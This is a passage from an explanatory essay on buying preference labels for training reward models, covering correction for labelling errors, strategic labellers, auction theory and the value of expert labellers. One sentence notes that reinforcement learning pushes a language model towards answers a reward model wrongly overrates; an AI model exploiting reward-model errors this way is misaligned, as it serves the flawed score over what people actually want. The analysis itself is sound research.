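The numerator subtracts the expected contribution of reversed labels. The denominator equals the care level and restores the penalty to its proper size. On average, the result is the penalty that correct labels would have given.

The correction cannot add information, though. With a care level of 0.1, the developer divides by 0.1, which magnifies chance variation in the labels tenfold. With a care level of zero, the formula is undefined because it requires dividing by zero.

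The developer also needs to know $\varepsilon$, and published figures differ widely. The textbook puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for HH-RLHF. Under the formula, the textbook's range implies a care level of at least 0.6, and the HH-RLHF estimate implies 0.22.

A single error rate is probably wrong, because labellers mislabel some items more often than others. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use the content of each pair to estimate the chance that its label is reversed.

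Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) do something similar in *CleanRM*, using a few reliable labels. They kept 5% of the labels in three datasets clean and corrupted the rest at rates that varied by item. Their method estimates how likely each item's label is to be wrong, choosing estimates that make the corrected labels match the clean ones on similar items. It then applies a correction like the one above to each item.

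On PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety dataset built by Ji and colleagues, the resulting reward model explained 80% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 65% without correction and 69% with a single error rate for all items.

The correction also improved the language model trained with the reward model. Qwen3-8B's safety score on HarmBench, a test using harmful requests, rose from 0.665 without the correction to 0.794 with it.

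These errors were simulated, and the labels scored single answers instead of comparing pairs, so the gains may be smaller on real preference labels. The researchers also got their clean labels for free, while a developer would have to pay experts for them. The developer might not need many, since in a test on one of the other datasets, clean labels on about 3% of the items gave most of the benefit.

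Filtering out suspicious labels has mixed results. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear preference, which helped when the errors were concentrated on close pairs, even though it discarded over half the data. It didn't help against random reversals, which are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. They also decided which pairs were clear by using their source of right answers, which no buyer has.

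### Rare dangers

Average accuracy counts every pair equally. Suppose a test has 10,000 pairs, 20 of which involve dangerous medical advice. A reward model can get all 20 wrong and still score 99.8%.

More data reduces the effect of random labelling errors only for the kinds of comparison it includes, and few comparisons involve rare dangers. If every careful labeller would reject an answer recommending a lethal dose, a labeller with a care level of 0.7 would still prefer it 15% of the time. A developer that buys one label per comparison, as OpenAI usually did for its summaries, would therefore mislabel about one in seven such cases. A majority vote of three labellers would cut this to about 6%.

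Careless labelling also makes a reward model underestimate how bad the worst answers are. With a care level of 0.7, an answer that every careful labeller would reject loses 85% of its direct comparisons, which gives a score gap of 1.73. An answer that only 80% of them would reject has a gap of 0.90, more than half as large.

Mistakes of this kind may matter more than you would expect from their number, because reinforcement learning pushes a model towards answers that the reward model overrates. Afsharrad and colleagues found that a reward model trained in the usual way, on simple better-or-worse labels, got 433 RewardBench pairs wrong and in some of them scored the worse answer up to 20 points higher. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 20-point lead means near certainty that the higher-scoring answer is preferred.

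A model that also used the labellers' ratings of how much better one answer was than the other made only 282 mistakes, none with a lead above about 2.5 points. The drop in the size of the mistakes is less certain than the drop in their number, because the two models' scores may be on different scales. Still, it costs the buyer little to ask labellers how much better an answer is.

In the table above, accuracy on safety barely fell until most labels were random. The researchers think this is because safety preferences are clearer than others. That may be true of the benchmark, but not of all safety data. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that most pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF are close to an even split. None of these experiments measured rare, severe cases separately, so we can learn little about them from the benchmark.

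### When careful people disagree

Two careful labellers can choose different answers without either being wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long. If 80% of careful people prefer one answer, the labels from the other 20% still correctly record what those people think. Without those labels, the reward model can't learn that the preference is 80% rather than unanimous.

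Correcting for errors that aren't there also distorts the reward model. Suppose all the labellers were careful and split 80 to 20, but the developer assumes that 15% of the labels are reversed. The correction turns 80% into 93%, and the score gap grows from 1.39 to 2.56. The reward model then understates the size of a real minority, and the language model will learn to cater to it less.

Estimates of error rates have the same weakness. A method that counts every minority label as an error will produce high error rates for subjective prompts, however hard the labellers worked.

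Some disagreement, however, reflects little real opinion. Wu asked 50 people to compare pairs of answers and explain their choices. In a fifth of the trials, the page secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed the swap only 9% of the time. One person, who had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, was shown the other explanation, which was wrong, and praised it as specific and accurate.

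This suggests that many preferences are weak, and that asking labellers to explain their choices, as some buyers do, is a poor test of whether they meant them. It doesn't prove that people had no preference, because they may not have reread the answer.

### Strategic labellers

A strategic labeller wants to change the finished model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what such labellers could achieve. In the paper's set-up, each labeller values certain features of an answer, and the developer wants the model that gives labellers the greatest average benefit.

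One of their examples shows why a labeller can gain by lying. One labeller cares only about detail and another only about warmth. Answer A scores 1/2 on both, while answer B scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both labellers are honest, A is worth 1 in total and B only 3/4, so the developer trains the model to give A, even though the first labeller prefers B.

Now the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail. A appears to be worth nothing to them, so its total falls to 1/2 and B wins. This labeller's benefit rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the true total falls from 1 to 3/4.

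Under one existing method for combining different people's preferences, a single strategic labeller can provably make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. The proof uses a labeller who disagrees with everyone else and pretends to care strongly about a feature that nobody, including that labeller, cares about.

A developer might look for a strategyproof method, meaning one in which nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with $k$ labellers, any strategyproof method will in the worst case deliver at most $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit. OpenAI hired about 40 labellers for InstructGPT, and the limit for a team of 40 is one-fortieth of the best possible average benefit.

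The reason is that, in voting theory, a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. That voter may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and both options may be bad.

One proposed compromise is to estimate each labeller's values separately and take the median for each feature. Exaggerating has little effect on a median, because a labeller who is already above it can't raise it by going higher. Under extra assumptions about which models are possible, the gain from lying shrinks as each labeller supplies more data, and if the number of labellers grows too, the result approaches the best model. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also limits the gain from misreporting without eliminating it.

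Ordinary RLHF may be harder to manipulate than the worst cases suggest. Labellers usually cannot report how strongly they prefer an answer, but they can exaggerate a preference by choosing the same way too consistently. For example, someone who would honestly choose concise answers 60% of the time can choose them every time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that when honest labellers already have firm preferences on every question, they have little room to exaggerate, and RLHF comes close to a strategyproof voting rule. Obvious cases would therefore be better protected than close ones.

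Hao and Duan's *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) takes a different approach. As Kleine Buening and colleagues describe it, the system collects labellers' feedback in sequence and combines it in a weighted average. Over time, it learns which labeller is the most accurate and adjusts the weights, so that labellers who misreport lose influence.

Losing influence punishes labellers only if they care about having it. A bored contractor who is paid the same regardless would hardly mind. The system also needs a way to find out who was accurate, which is missing when there is no right answer.

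The number of paid labellers who are strategic in this sense is unknown. Most don't know which company they work for and supply a tiny share of the data, so they have little reason to label strategically. The risk is greater when a few people supply most of the labels, as on WebGPT.

### What extra care is worth to the buyer

Liu, Wang and colleagues assume how much the buyer values care, because the link between label quality and the finished model is unclear. For random errors, the care-level formula implies that $n$ labels on close pairs with care level $\eta$ contain roughly as much information as $\eta^2 n$ fully careful ones. A thousand such labels are therefore equivalent to about 490 fully careful ones at a care level of 0.7, and about 810 at 0.9.

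Raising care from 0.7 to 0.9 is thus like buying 65% more labels. If each label costs a dollar, the buyer should pay up to 65 cents more per label for the added care, but only if it would otherwise have bought more labels. A developer that already has plenty of labels should pay less. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, raising care from zero to 0.2 added 20 to 30 points of win rate, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 added fewer than 10.

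When errors are biased, buying more labels can't make up for a lack of care, and a modest improvement in care may be worth nothing to the buyer. In the earlier example, where rushed labellers always chose the longer answer, raising the share of careful judgements from 70% to 80% would still leave the better answer with only 48% of the votes. At 85% it would get 51%, and the reward model would rank the pair correctly.

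Careful labelling matters most on rare and dangerous items, where there are few other labels to offset a mistake that may do serious harm. A developer could reasonably pay several times as much for a careful judgement about a drug dose as for one about a poem. Higher pay is unlikely to stop a strategic labeller, who already reads carefully. Limiting how much of the data any one person supplies would do more to reduce that risk.

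## What does Myerson's theory say when quality can be checked?

If the buyer can check every label against an agreed standard and refuse to pay for work that falls short, labellers gain nothing by rushing. The buyer's remaining problem is to set a price without knowing the lowest amount each labeller would accept. Myerson's auction theory, adapted for a buyer instead of a seller, gives the best price exactly.

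Suppose an hour of checked labels is worth $40 to the buyer, and labellers' costs are spread evenly between $10 and $30 an hour. A labeller's cost is the lowest pay they would accept for an hour of work good enough to pass the check. It covers the effort of reading both answers and whatever they could earn elsewhere.

A buyer who knew each labeller's cost would pay exactly that cost and gain $20 an hour on average. But if the buyer asks labellers for their costs and promises to pay whatever they claim, they will all claim $30.

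### Making honesty pay

The buyer could use sealed bids, haggling, lotteries or other schemes, too many to examine one by one. Myerson uses the revelation principle to narrow the search. For any scheme the buyer might devise, there is an equivalent one in which the buyer asks labellers for their costs and honesty is their best reply. If a bidding scheme leads everyone to inflate their cost by $3, for example, the buyer can ask for true costs and add the $3 itself. Anyone who could gain by lying in the new scheme could have gained by bidding differently in the old one. The buyer therefore loses nothing by considering only schemes that reward honesty.

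Such a scheme sets the chance $q(c)$ of getting the job and the average pay $t(c)$ for each reported cost $c$. An honest labeller makes an average profit of $t(c) - c\,q(c)$.

Compare a labeller who costs $12 an hour with one who costs $20. Neither gains by copying the other's report if

$$t(12) - 12\,q(12) \ge t(20) - 12\,q(20)$$

$$t(20) - 20\,q(20) \ge t(12) - 20\,q(12)$$

Adding the two lines cancels the pay and leaves

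$$8\,[q(12) - q(20)] \ge 0$$

The cheaper labeller must therefore have at least as good a chance of getting the job. The job is worth $8 more to the $12 labeller than to the $20 labeller, so if claiming a high cost improved the odds enough to tempt the $20 labeller, it would tempt the $12 labeller even more. *The Theory of Incentives I* (Laffont and Martimort, 2001), a standard textbook, proves this for any pair of costs.

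Honesty also has a price. A labeller who costs $12 can always claim $13, which would bring the profit of a $13 labeller plus an extra dollar whenever they get the job. To keep the $12 labeller honest, the buyer has to match that. The $13 labeller needs the same inducement not to claim $14, and so on up to $30. Adding up these steps gives the information rent, the profit a labeller keeps because the buyer doesn't know their cost:

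$$U(c) = \int_c^{30} q(s)\, ds$$

The formula assumes that a labeller at the top of the cost range earns no profit. If the buyer hires every labeller whose cost is $25 or less and nobody else, the labeller whose cost is $12 earns a rent of $13, the same as under a flat price of $25.

The rent depends only on who gets the job. Myerson concludes that two schemes cost the buyer the same on average if they hire the same people and leave the most expensive labeller with no rent. A developer therefore can't save money by replacing a posted rate with bidding unless the change also alters who gets hired.

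### Virtual cost and the best price

If 20 labellers have costs of $11, $12 and so on up to $30, a buyer who offers $24 hires 14 of them and gains $16 on each. Raising the price to $25 brings in a fifteenth, who adds $15, but the buyer must also pay the other 14 a dollar more, so the net gain is $1. Raising it again to $26 would add $14 from a sixteenth labeller but cost an extra $15 for the rest, so the buyer should stop at $25.

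A labeller's virtual cost includes both their own cost and the extra pay that hiring them forces the buyer to give cheaper labellers:

$$c + \frac{F(c)}{f(c)}$$

Here $F(c)$ is the share of labellers whose cost is $c$ or less, and $f(c)$ measures how many have costs close to $c$. The extra pay is large when many labellers have costs below $c$ and few have costs close to it. In the example, $F(c)$ is $(c-10)/20$ and $f(c)$ is $1/20$, so virtual cost is $2c - 10$.

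The buyer should hire anyone whose virtual cost is at most $40, which means anyone who costs $25 or less. The table gives averages over all labellers, including those who refuse the offer:

| Price per hour | Share who accept | Buyer's average gain | Labellers' average rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 50% | $10.00 | $2.50 |
| $25 | 75% | $11.25 | $5.63 |
| $30 | 100% | $10.00 | $10.00 |

At $25 the buyer turns away a quarter of the labellers, although each would have done work worth at least $10 more than it cost them. Paying $25 instead of $30 gains the buyer $1.25 and loses labellers about $4.38. A buyer who valued labellers' income as highly as its own money would pay $30 and hire everyone.

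Myerson's proof implies that a buyer who wants an hour from every suitable labeller can't do better than the posted price. A buyer with only one job to fill should hold an auction instead. The lowest bidder gets the job and receives the second-lowest bid or $25, whichever is lower.

The best price rises by 50 cents for each extra dollar the work is worth, until it reaches $30 at a value of $50. Above that value, the buyer turns nobody away. If careful judgements about drug doses are worth $100 an hour, the buyer would lose far more by refusing a qualified labeller than it could save in rent.

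Better information about costs also changes the price the buyer should offer. Suppose the buyer can tell which labellers have costs of $10 to $20 and which have costs of $20 to $30. It should offer $20 to the lower-cost group and $30 to the higher-cost group. Everyone then accepts, and the buyer's average gain is $15. If the groups live in different countries, this is a reason to pay them differently even when their labels are equally good.

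With one job to fill, the buyer should even choose a $22 labeller from the more expensive group over a $19 labeller from the cheaper one, because the first has a virtual cost of $24 and the second has a virtual cost of $28. Myerson finds the same bias in ordinary auctions, where the seller handicaps bidders who might value the object most, to discourage them from bidding low.

### Ironing

The method described so far works only if virtual cost rises with cost, a condition Myerson calls regularity. Most of the common single-peaked distributions meet this condition, but it can fail when the workforce mixes groups that the buyer can't tell apart.

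Suppose ten labellers cost $12 an hour, two cost $20 and eight cost $24. Hiring the ten cheapest costs $120 an hour. Hiring twelve means paying them all $20, or $240, so the two extra labellers add $60 each. Hiring all twenty at $24 costs $480, so the last eight add $30 each. Virtual cost therefore rises from $12 to $60, then falls to $30. If an hour of labelling is worth $40 to the buyer, the buyer would like to hire the $24 labellers and skip the $20 ones, but the $20 labellers would claim to cost $24.

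Myerson's solution, called ironing, is to "pool" the $20 and $24 labellers, which means treating them alike. These ten add $360 to the bill, or $36 each. That is less than $40, so the buyer hires everyone at $24 and gains $320. Hiring only the ten cheapest would have brought $280, and stopping at twelve would have brought $240. If only pooled labellers were competing for a single job, the buyer would choose between them at random, even though some cost less than others.

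### Buying more from cheaper suppliers

A buyer dealing with a data vendor also has to decide how much to order. Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, study a regulator with a similar problem. The regulator bases a monopoly's price and subsidy on the cost the firm reports, and chooses them so that the firm never makes a loss and never gains by misreporting.

Suppose the first hour of labels is worth about $40 to a developer, and each further hour is worth a dollar less than the one before. The vendor's cost again lies between $10 and $30 an hour. The developer would buy about 20 hours from a vendor known to cost $20 an hour. If that cost is hidden, the developer should stop when the value of another hour falls to the vendor's virtual cost of $30, which happens after about 10 hours. A vendor with the lowest possible cost still gets the full order of 30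 hours.

Hidden costs can also reduce quality, even if the buyer can check what arrives. *Regulating a Monopoly with Quality Choice under Asymmetric Information* extends Baron and Myerson's model to a firm whose quality can vary. Both quantity and quality are lower than they would be if the regulator knew the firm's costs. Similarly, a developer might order only one reading of each answer from a high-cost vendor, when it would have paid for two if it had known the vendor's cost.

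### Fixed prices, reimbursement and hourly pay

Baron and Myerson take the supplier's cost as given. Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, let the supplier reduce it through effort that the buyer can't see. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), a background paper to Tirole's Nobel prize, explains that the buyer sees the final bill but can't tell whether a high one reflects a hard job or too little effort.

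In Laffont and Tirole's solution, the buyer offers a menu of contracts. The supplier announces an expected cost, which determines a lump sum and the share of any overrun that the buyer will cover. If the share is half, a vendor that announces $20,000 and spends $22,000 gets $1,000 towards the overrun. The most efficient supplier chooses a fixed price, with no overruns covered, which gives it the full incentive to cut costs. Less efficient suppliers choose contracts that cover part of their costs. Offering every supplier the same fixed price would be expensive, because the price would have to be high enough for the least efficient supplier, and the efficient ones would receive it too.

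For a labeller, the main cost is time. Per-item pay is therefore a fixed price, and hourly pay is cost reimbursement. Suppose a buyer offers three kinds of pay for a batch of checked comparisons, and every labeller values an hour of their time at $20. Their profit, after subtracting the value of their time, depends on how long they need:

| Time needed | $50 a batch | $30 a batch plus $10 an hour | $20 an hour |
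|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | $20 | $15 | $0 |
| 2.5 hours | $0 | $5 | $0 |
| 4 hours | −$30 | −$10 | $0 |

The fastest labeller chooses the batch price, the middle one chooses the mixture and the slowest chooses hourly pay. Saving an hour is worth $20 to a labeller under the batch price, $10 under the mixture and nothing under hourly pay. These prices only illustrate the pattern, since the best menu depends on how labellers' speeds vary.

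Full reimbursement is not usually part of the best menu, because it removes any reason to cut costs. But the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a result by the economist William Rogerson that, under particular assumptions about costs and effort, a simpler menu with only a fixed price and full reimbursement secures at least three-quarters of the best menu's benefit. A buyer could apply this by letting labellers choose between a rate per item and a rate per hour. The Mechanical Turk bonuses for people earning under $15 an hour worked similarly.

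As with the auto glass company's piece rates, the effect of a pay scheme is hard to isolate when people can choose it. Telephone companies whose regulators capped their prices, a kind of fixed-price contract, charged less and made more profit than companies with cost-based prices. But the Academy cautions that efficient firms are also more likely to choose such contracts.

### What the theory predicts about labels

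When the buyer can check quality, the price determines how many people work and who they are, while quality stays at the standard the buyer set. In the main example, raising the price from $20 to $25 increases the share of labellers who accept from half to three-quarters, but their labels pass the same check. A buyer who wants better labels should raise the standard and pay what it takes to meet it. If a stricter standard adds $4 to every labeller's cost, the buyer benefits when it raises the value of an hour's work by more than $4.

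The buyer also needs to know how costs are distributed, and Myerson gives the usual warning of "garbage-in, garbage-out". If costs actually ranged from $20 to $40, a buyer who still offered $25 would hire a quarter of the labellers and gain $3.75 on average, while an offer of $30 would have brought $5. Labellers would still have no reason to lie.

Myerson's main result also assumes that labellers' costs are independent. If costs are correlated, for instance because a batch is hard for everyone, the buyer could in theory eliminate the rent with side bets, in which anyone who reports a high cost owes money if the others report low ones. This would require fining labellers, which is impossible if their pay can't fall below zero.

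The buyer may find it harder to stick to the price than to calculate it. After turning away a labeller who costs $27, the buyer will be tempted to return and offer $28, for a gain of $12. If labellers expect that, more of them will refuse $25. They also have reason to hide low costs if revealing them leads to lower pay next time. The Academy describes a similar problem in which a firm may not invest in cutting its costs if it expects the regulator to respond by paying it less. For the same reason, the shrinking time limits that Mercor's workers described could discourage labellers from finding faster ways to work.

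For preference labels, the most doubtful assumption is that the check on quality works. Laffont and Martimort assume that a court could verify both what the supplier delivered and what the buyer paid. That is nearly true of code that a computer can test, but not of comparisons of summaries, on which OpenAI's own researchers agreed only 73% of the time. A working check also lets the buyer ignore why a labeller accepts low pay, because someone who accepts $12 for an hour delivers the same work as someone who needs $24. If the buyer can't check the work, the $12 labeller may be accepting less because they don't plan to read the answers.

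## What changes when quality cannot be checked?

When a buyer can't check labels, the cheapest labeller may also be the worst. A low bid may come from someone who plans to click at random, or from someone who lacks expertise that pays better elsewhere, such as pharmacology.

Suppose the labellers' costs are still spread evenly between $10 and $30 an hour, but an hour's work from a labeller with cost $c$ is now worth $3c - 10$ dollars. An hour is then worth $20 from the cheapest labeller and $80 from the most expensive. The buyer knows this pattern but can't see any one labeller's cost or quality, and no contract can make pay depend on quality.

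Two labellers bid for one job, and the lower bidder wins and is paid the amount the other bid. Each does best by bidding their true cost, because the bid affects whether they win but not how much they are paid. On average, the lower cost is $16.67 and the higher is $23.33. The buyer therefore pays $23.33 for work worth $40, and gains $16.67. If the buyer instead picks a labeller at random and pays a fixed $30, it gets work worth $50 on average and gains $20.

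Adding bidders makes the auction worse for the buyer, because the winner tends to come from nearer the bottom of the range. The buyer's average gain falls to $14 with four bidders and $12 with nine, while picking a bidder at random still brings $20.

Cutting the fixed price doesn't help either. At $25, labellers with higher costs leave and the average value of an hour falls by $7.50 to $42.50, while the buyer saves only $5. Offering more than $30 would waste money, since everyone already accepts $30. A higher price improves the average label here only by attracting better labellers, not by making anyone work harder.

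### Why the buyer can't choose the costlier labeller

A buyer who knew both labellers' costs would hire the one with the higher cost, pay exactly that cost and gain $36.67 on average. But under Myerson's condition, labellers report their costs honestly only if those with lower costs have at least as good a chance of the job. The condition depends only on labellers' costs and pay, so it still applies when the labeller with the higher cost does better work.

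The buyer's real gain from hiring someone is the value of their work minus their virtual cost, which is $2c - 10$ in this example. Economists call the difference the virtual surplus:

$$(3c - 10) - (2c - 10) = c$$

The buyer would like the chance of getting the job to rise with $c$, but labellers will report $c$ honestly only if that chance falls or stays level. The buyer therefore does best by keeping it level. This is ironing again, but the buyer now has to pool the entire range of labellers. The average of $c$ is $20, so no scheme that fills this job can gain the buyer more than that.

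### Take-it-or-leave-it offers

In *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, Manelli and Vincent (1995) were the first to work out what a buyer should do when suppliers know their own quality and the buyer doesn't. They found that auctions often serve such buyers badly. In an earlier version of the paper (1992), they observed that awarding contracts to the lowest bidder typically gets the buyer the lowest quality.

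Often the best alternative is for the buyer to put the suppliers in order, make the first one a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and go to the next only if the first refuses. In the example, the offer is $30 and the first labeller always accepts, so the result is the same as hiring at random. Labellers can't win the job by asking for less. The buyer can also base the order on what it already knows, such as scores on a screening test.

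An advertised hourly rate works in much the same way, because the vendor sets the rate and applicants accept it or look elsewhere. Vendors may have chosen this method for convenience, but the theory gives them a reason not to let labellers underbid one another.

### A floor under the bids

Hiring at random gives up all the savings from competition, which is too drastic if quality is a worry only among the cheapest suppliers. *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns* (Lopomo, Persico and Villa, 2023) proposes a compromise called the lowball lottery auction. The buyer announces a floor price and a reserve price, and accepts only bids between the two. The lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid. If several suppliers bid the floor price, the buyer picks one of them at random and pays that price.

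Low-cost suppliers can still take part, but they can't gain an advantage by bidding very low. Suppose the price floor is $25. Labellers with costs of $12 and $18 would both bid $25, and the buyer would choose between them at random. If their costs were $18 and $28, the labeller with the lower cost would win and be paid $28.

Write $w(c)$ for the virtual surplus from a labeller with cost $c$. The reserve price is the highest cost at which $w$ is still positive, as in Myerson's auction. The floor price is

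$$p_L = \max\{\,p : w(p) \ge \mathbb{E}[\,w(c) \mid c \le p\,]\,\}$$

The buyer keeps raising the floor as long as a labeller whose cost equals the floor is at least as good a deal as the average labeller whose cost is below it.

An example in the working-paper version, by Lopomo, Persico and Villa (2022), shows how much a price floor can gain the buyer. Rescaled to labellers who cost $10 to $30 an hour, the example has an hour's work worth $10 from the cheapest labeller, $40 from a $20 labeller and $50 from the most expensive, so quality rises steeply at first and then levels off. With two labellers, the buyer gains $6.67 either by running an ordinary auction or by choosing a labeller at random and paying $30. The best floor is $25, where the virtual surplus is $7.50, equal to its average over all lower costs. With that floor the buyer gains $7.37, about 10% more than with either other method.

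The result requires a virtual surplus with a single peak, rising with cost up to some point and then falling. If it falls throughout, the best floor is too low to have any effect, and the buyer should run Myerson's auction. If it rises throughout, the floor reaches the top of the range and the buyer picks a supplier at random. The proof also assumes that suppliers don't collude and that their costs are drawn independently from the same distribution. Neither the floor nor the reserve depends on how many suppliers bid, and with the best floor, extra bidders help the buyer again.

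Public buyers already use cruder versions of the idea. Many reject bids that look abnormally low, and some Italian authorities have thrown out both the highest and the lowest bids. But bidders can exploit the Italian rule by all bidding the same high price, because any different bid is thrown out. Lopomo and colleagues report that earlier research by Francesco Decarolis found bids under this rule so close together that the winner was nearly random. Delays and cost overruns were still lower than in auctions won by the lowest bidder, which suggests that the lowest bidders were worse.

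Lopomo and colleagues used Decarolis's data on Italian public works contracts to estimate the value of a floor price. The government's gain was 15% higher than in the auctions it had held under the strongest link between cost and quality that they considered, and about 2.5% higher under a link half as strong. They assumed the strength of the link rather than estimating it, so the data don't show which figure is more accurate. Kellogg Insight's *How to Award Contracts When You’re Concerned about Quality* (2024) puts the saving at a few percentage points, after allowing for the higher prices the government would have paid at the start.

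### Several gaps instead of one floor

Quality might also rise fastest with price among the most expensive suppliers. Perhaps most labellers are about equally good at judging medical answers, and only the few who have practised medicine are much better. A floor price would then suppress competition among the cheaper labellers, where underbidding does little harm to quality.

In *Optimal Procurement Design*, Zhang (2026) solves the problem for a virtual surplus that rises and falls any finite number of times. The buyer accepts bids only within certain intervals, and suppliers compete on price inside each one. A supplier whose cost falls in a gap between intervals bids the lowest price in the next interval up, where the buyer breaks ties at random. The gaps cover the cost ranges that ironing would pool. Myerson's auction, Manelli and Vincent's random choice and the lowball lottery are special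 cases.

In one of Zhang's examples, the buyer purchases equipment, and more expensive equipment lasts longer. If we rescale this example to the labellers, an hour's work is worth about $25 from the cheapest labeller, $34 from one who costs $20, and $71 from the most expensive. The best rule accepts any bid from $10 to $16.92, or a bid of exactly $30. With this rule the buyer gains $8.96 on average, compared with $8.26 from an ordinary auction and $7.88 from a random choice.

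The gap gives labellers a reason to underbid. Two labellers who each cost $20 should both bid $30, which gives each an even chance of a $10 profit, or $5 on average. If one bid $16.92 instead, that labeller would certainly win and, under the usual rule, still receive the other's $30. Zhang therefore cuts the winner's pay to $23.46 whenever one bid is in the lower interval and the other is $30. Underbidding then brings a certain profit of $3.46, which is less than the $5 average from bidding $30.

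These rules may be too complicated for hiring labellers, because labellers would have to understand why they can bid $15 or $30 but not $20. The buyer would also need to know in some detail how quality varies with cost.

### A noisy check that can void the contract

Zhang's buyer learns nothing about quality until long after paying, but a data buyer can usually learn something sooner by running statistics on the labels it receives. Hu, Wainwright and Bates (2026), in *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, study a buyer who wants to estimate a single number, such as how often an image classifier agrees with people. Each provider privately knows its cost per sample and how noisy its samples are. The buyer purchases everything from one provider and weighs the cost against the accuracy of the estimate.

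If the buyer knew how noisy each provider's data were, it could compare them by price per unit of information. Suppose provider A bids $1 a sample and provider B bids $3, but B's samples are twice as informative. Two of A's samples give the buyer as much information as one of B's and cost $2, so A wins. The buyer pays A $1.50 a sample, the price at which the two providers would be equally good value. A's pay doesn't depend on its own bid, so it has no reason to misstate its costs.

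A does have a reason to exaggerate its quality. Say the buyer orders 1,000 samples from A for $1,500, which leaves A a profit of $500. If A claims that its samples are as informative as B's, the rule raises the price to $3 and cuts the order to 500. A still receives $1,500, but its profit doubles to $1,000, and the buyer gets half the information it paid for.

Hu and colleagues therefore add a test in which the buyer estimates the noise from the delivered data itself. If the data look noisier than the provider claimed, the buyer voids the contract and pays nothing, even though the provider has already paid for the work. Providers would do best by being completely honest if the test were perfect. With an imperfect test, they do nearly as well as possible by being almost honest, claiming slightly lower quality and asking a slightly higher price to cover the risk of failing by bad luck. As orders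 grow, these distortions shrink toward zero, and the buyer does about as well as if it had known each provider's quality. For a well-behaved test, quadrupling the order roughly halves the distortion.

The test should be lenient, because an honest provider fails about half the time if the buyer voids the contract whenever its estimate is worse than the claim. Hu and colleagues simulated the scheme with a public set of image labels, letting providers pass off repeated or closely related labels as independent ones. Without a test, providers profited most by exaggerating their quality as much as possible. A strict test led them to understate it considerably, while a test that allowed for chance brought their claims close to the truth.

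The scheme suits contracts with vendors better than contracts with individual labellers, whose orders are small and who could hardly afford to lose all their pay to a false alarm. The model assumes that every provider's data are right on average and differ only in noise, so labellers who always choose the longer answer would look very consistent and might well pass the test. The buyer keeps the data when it voids a contract, so a vendor would be wise to insist that somebody other than the buyer run the test. Each provider's quality is fixed in the model, so the test helps the buyer find good data but doesn't make anyone work harder.

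### Are costlier labellers better?

The case for a fixed price or a floor depends on quality rising with cost, and many buyers believe it does. Practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) regarded experts as a gold standard, and seven of them said limits on money or time kept them from using experts regularly. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images, researchers hired experts through Surge AI at $250 an hour to judge answers. They still had significant difficulty getting the experts to agree.

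Theory also gives a reason to expect low bids from people who will do poor work, even if everyone is equally skilled. In an extension of their model, Lopomo and colleagues let suppliers choose how hard to work after winning. With the numbers scaled to labellers, doing the job properly costs everyone $20 an hour. One labeller would save nothing by slacking and bids $20. Another could save $10 by working half as hard but would lose $5 on average in penalties, so this labeller can bid $15 and win the auction.

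Measurements are scarcer, and some come from other kinds of labelling. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), students and online workers decided what "they" referred to in sentences. The students cost $68.75 per 100 examples, compared with $40.98 for the online workers, and were more accurate. But the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 online workers, which raised the cost of usable work to $93.33 per 100 examples. The researchers conclude that the online workers were cheaper per correct answer, at $59.82 per 100, but that figure seems to leave out the discarded work. The students were right 80.8% of the time, so 100 correct answers from them cost about $85. The online workers would have cost more than that even if all their usable answers had been correct.

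The clearest evidence on preferences comes from creative writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with postgraduate training in writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared passages by people and by AI. When the AI worked from prompts alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers thought the AI wrote better. The trained readers also agreed with one another more about quality, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.08 for the general readers.

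Much of this disagreement probably comes from taste. If it all came from random clicking, the care-level formula would make a trained reader's label worth about five general readers' labels. But *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) finds that readers fall into groups that value different things in a story, and that one group, made up largely of lay readers, favours accessible prose and rich language. A developer that wants to please the general public could therefore make its model worse by paying for trained readers.

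The advantage of expertise can also shrink as models improve. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts preferred human writing to AI writing 82.7% of the time, 38.7 percentage points more often than lay readers. After the researchers trained the AI further on particular authors' books, the gap fell to 6.7 points and both groups preferred the AI.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) required labellers to have relevant degrees for science questions and professional experience for programming questions. Agreement was almost identical on science, programming and general questions, at about 0.9. This is weak evidence about whether the specialists were better, because the researchers had kept only the three labels that agreed most on each item and dropped items with large disagreements. They also didn't have generalists label the same technical items.

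Evidence on safety labels is thin too. The "domain experts" who marked YouTube videos as harmful for *MetaHarm* (2025) were ten communication and media students with extensive training. They agreed 87% of the time on addictive content but only 59% on hate and harassment.

Whether an expert's label is better also depends on what the developer wants it for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between labellers who extend the developer's own judgement, those who supply evidence about some question, and those with the authority to decide how a model should behave. Knowing pharmacology makes someone a better source of evidence about a drug dose, but it gives them no more right than anyone else to decide how blunt a chatbot should be.

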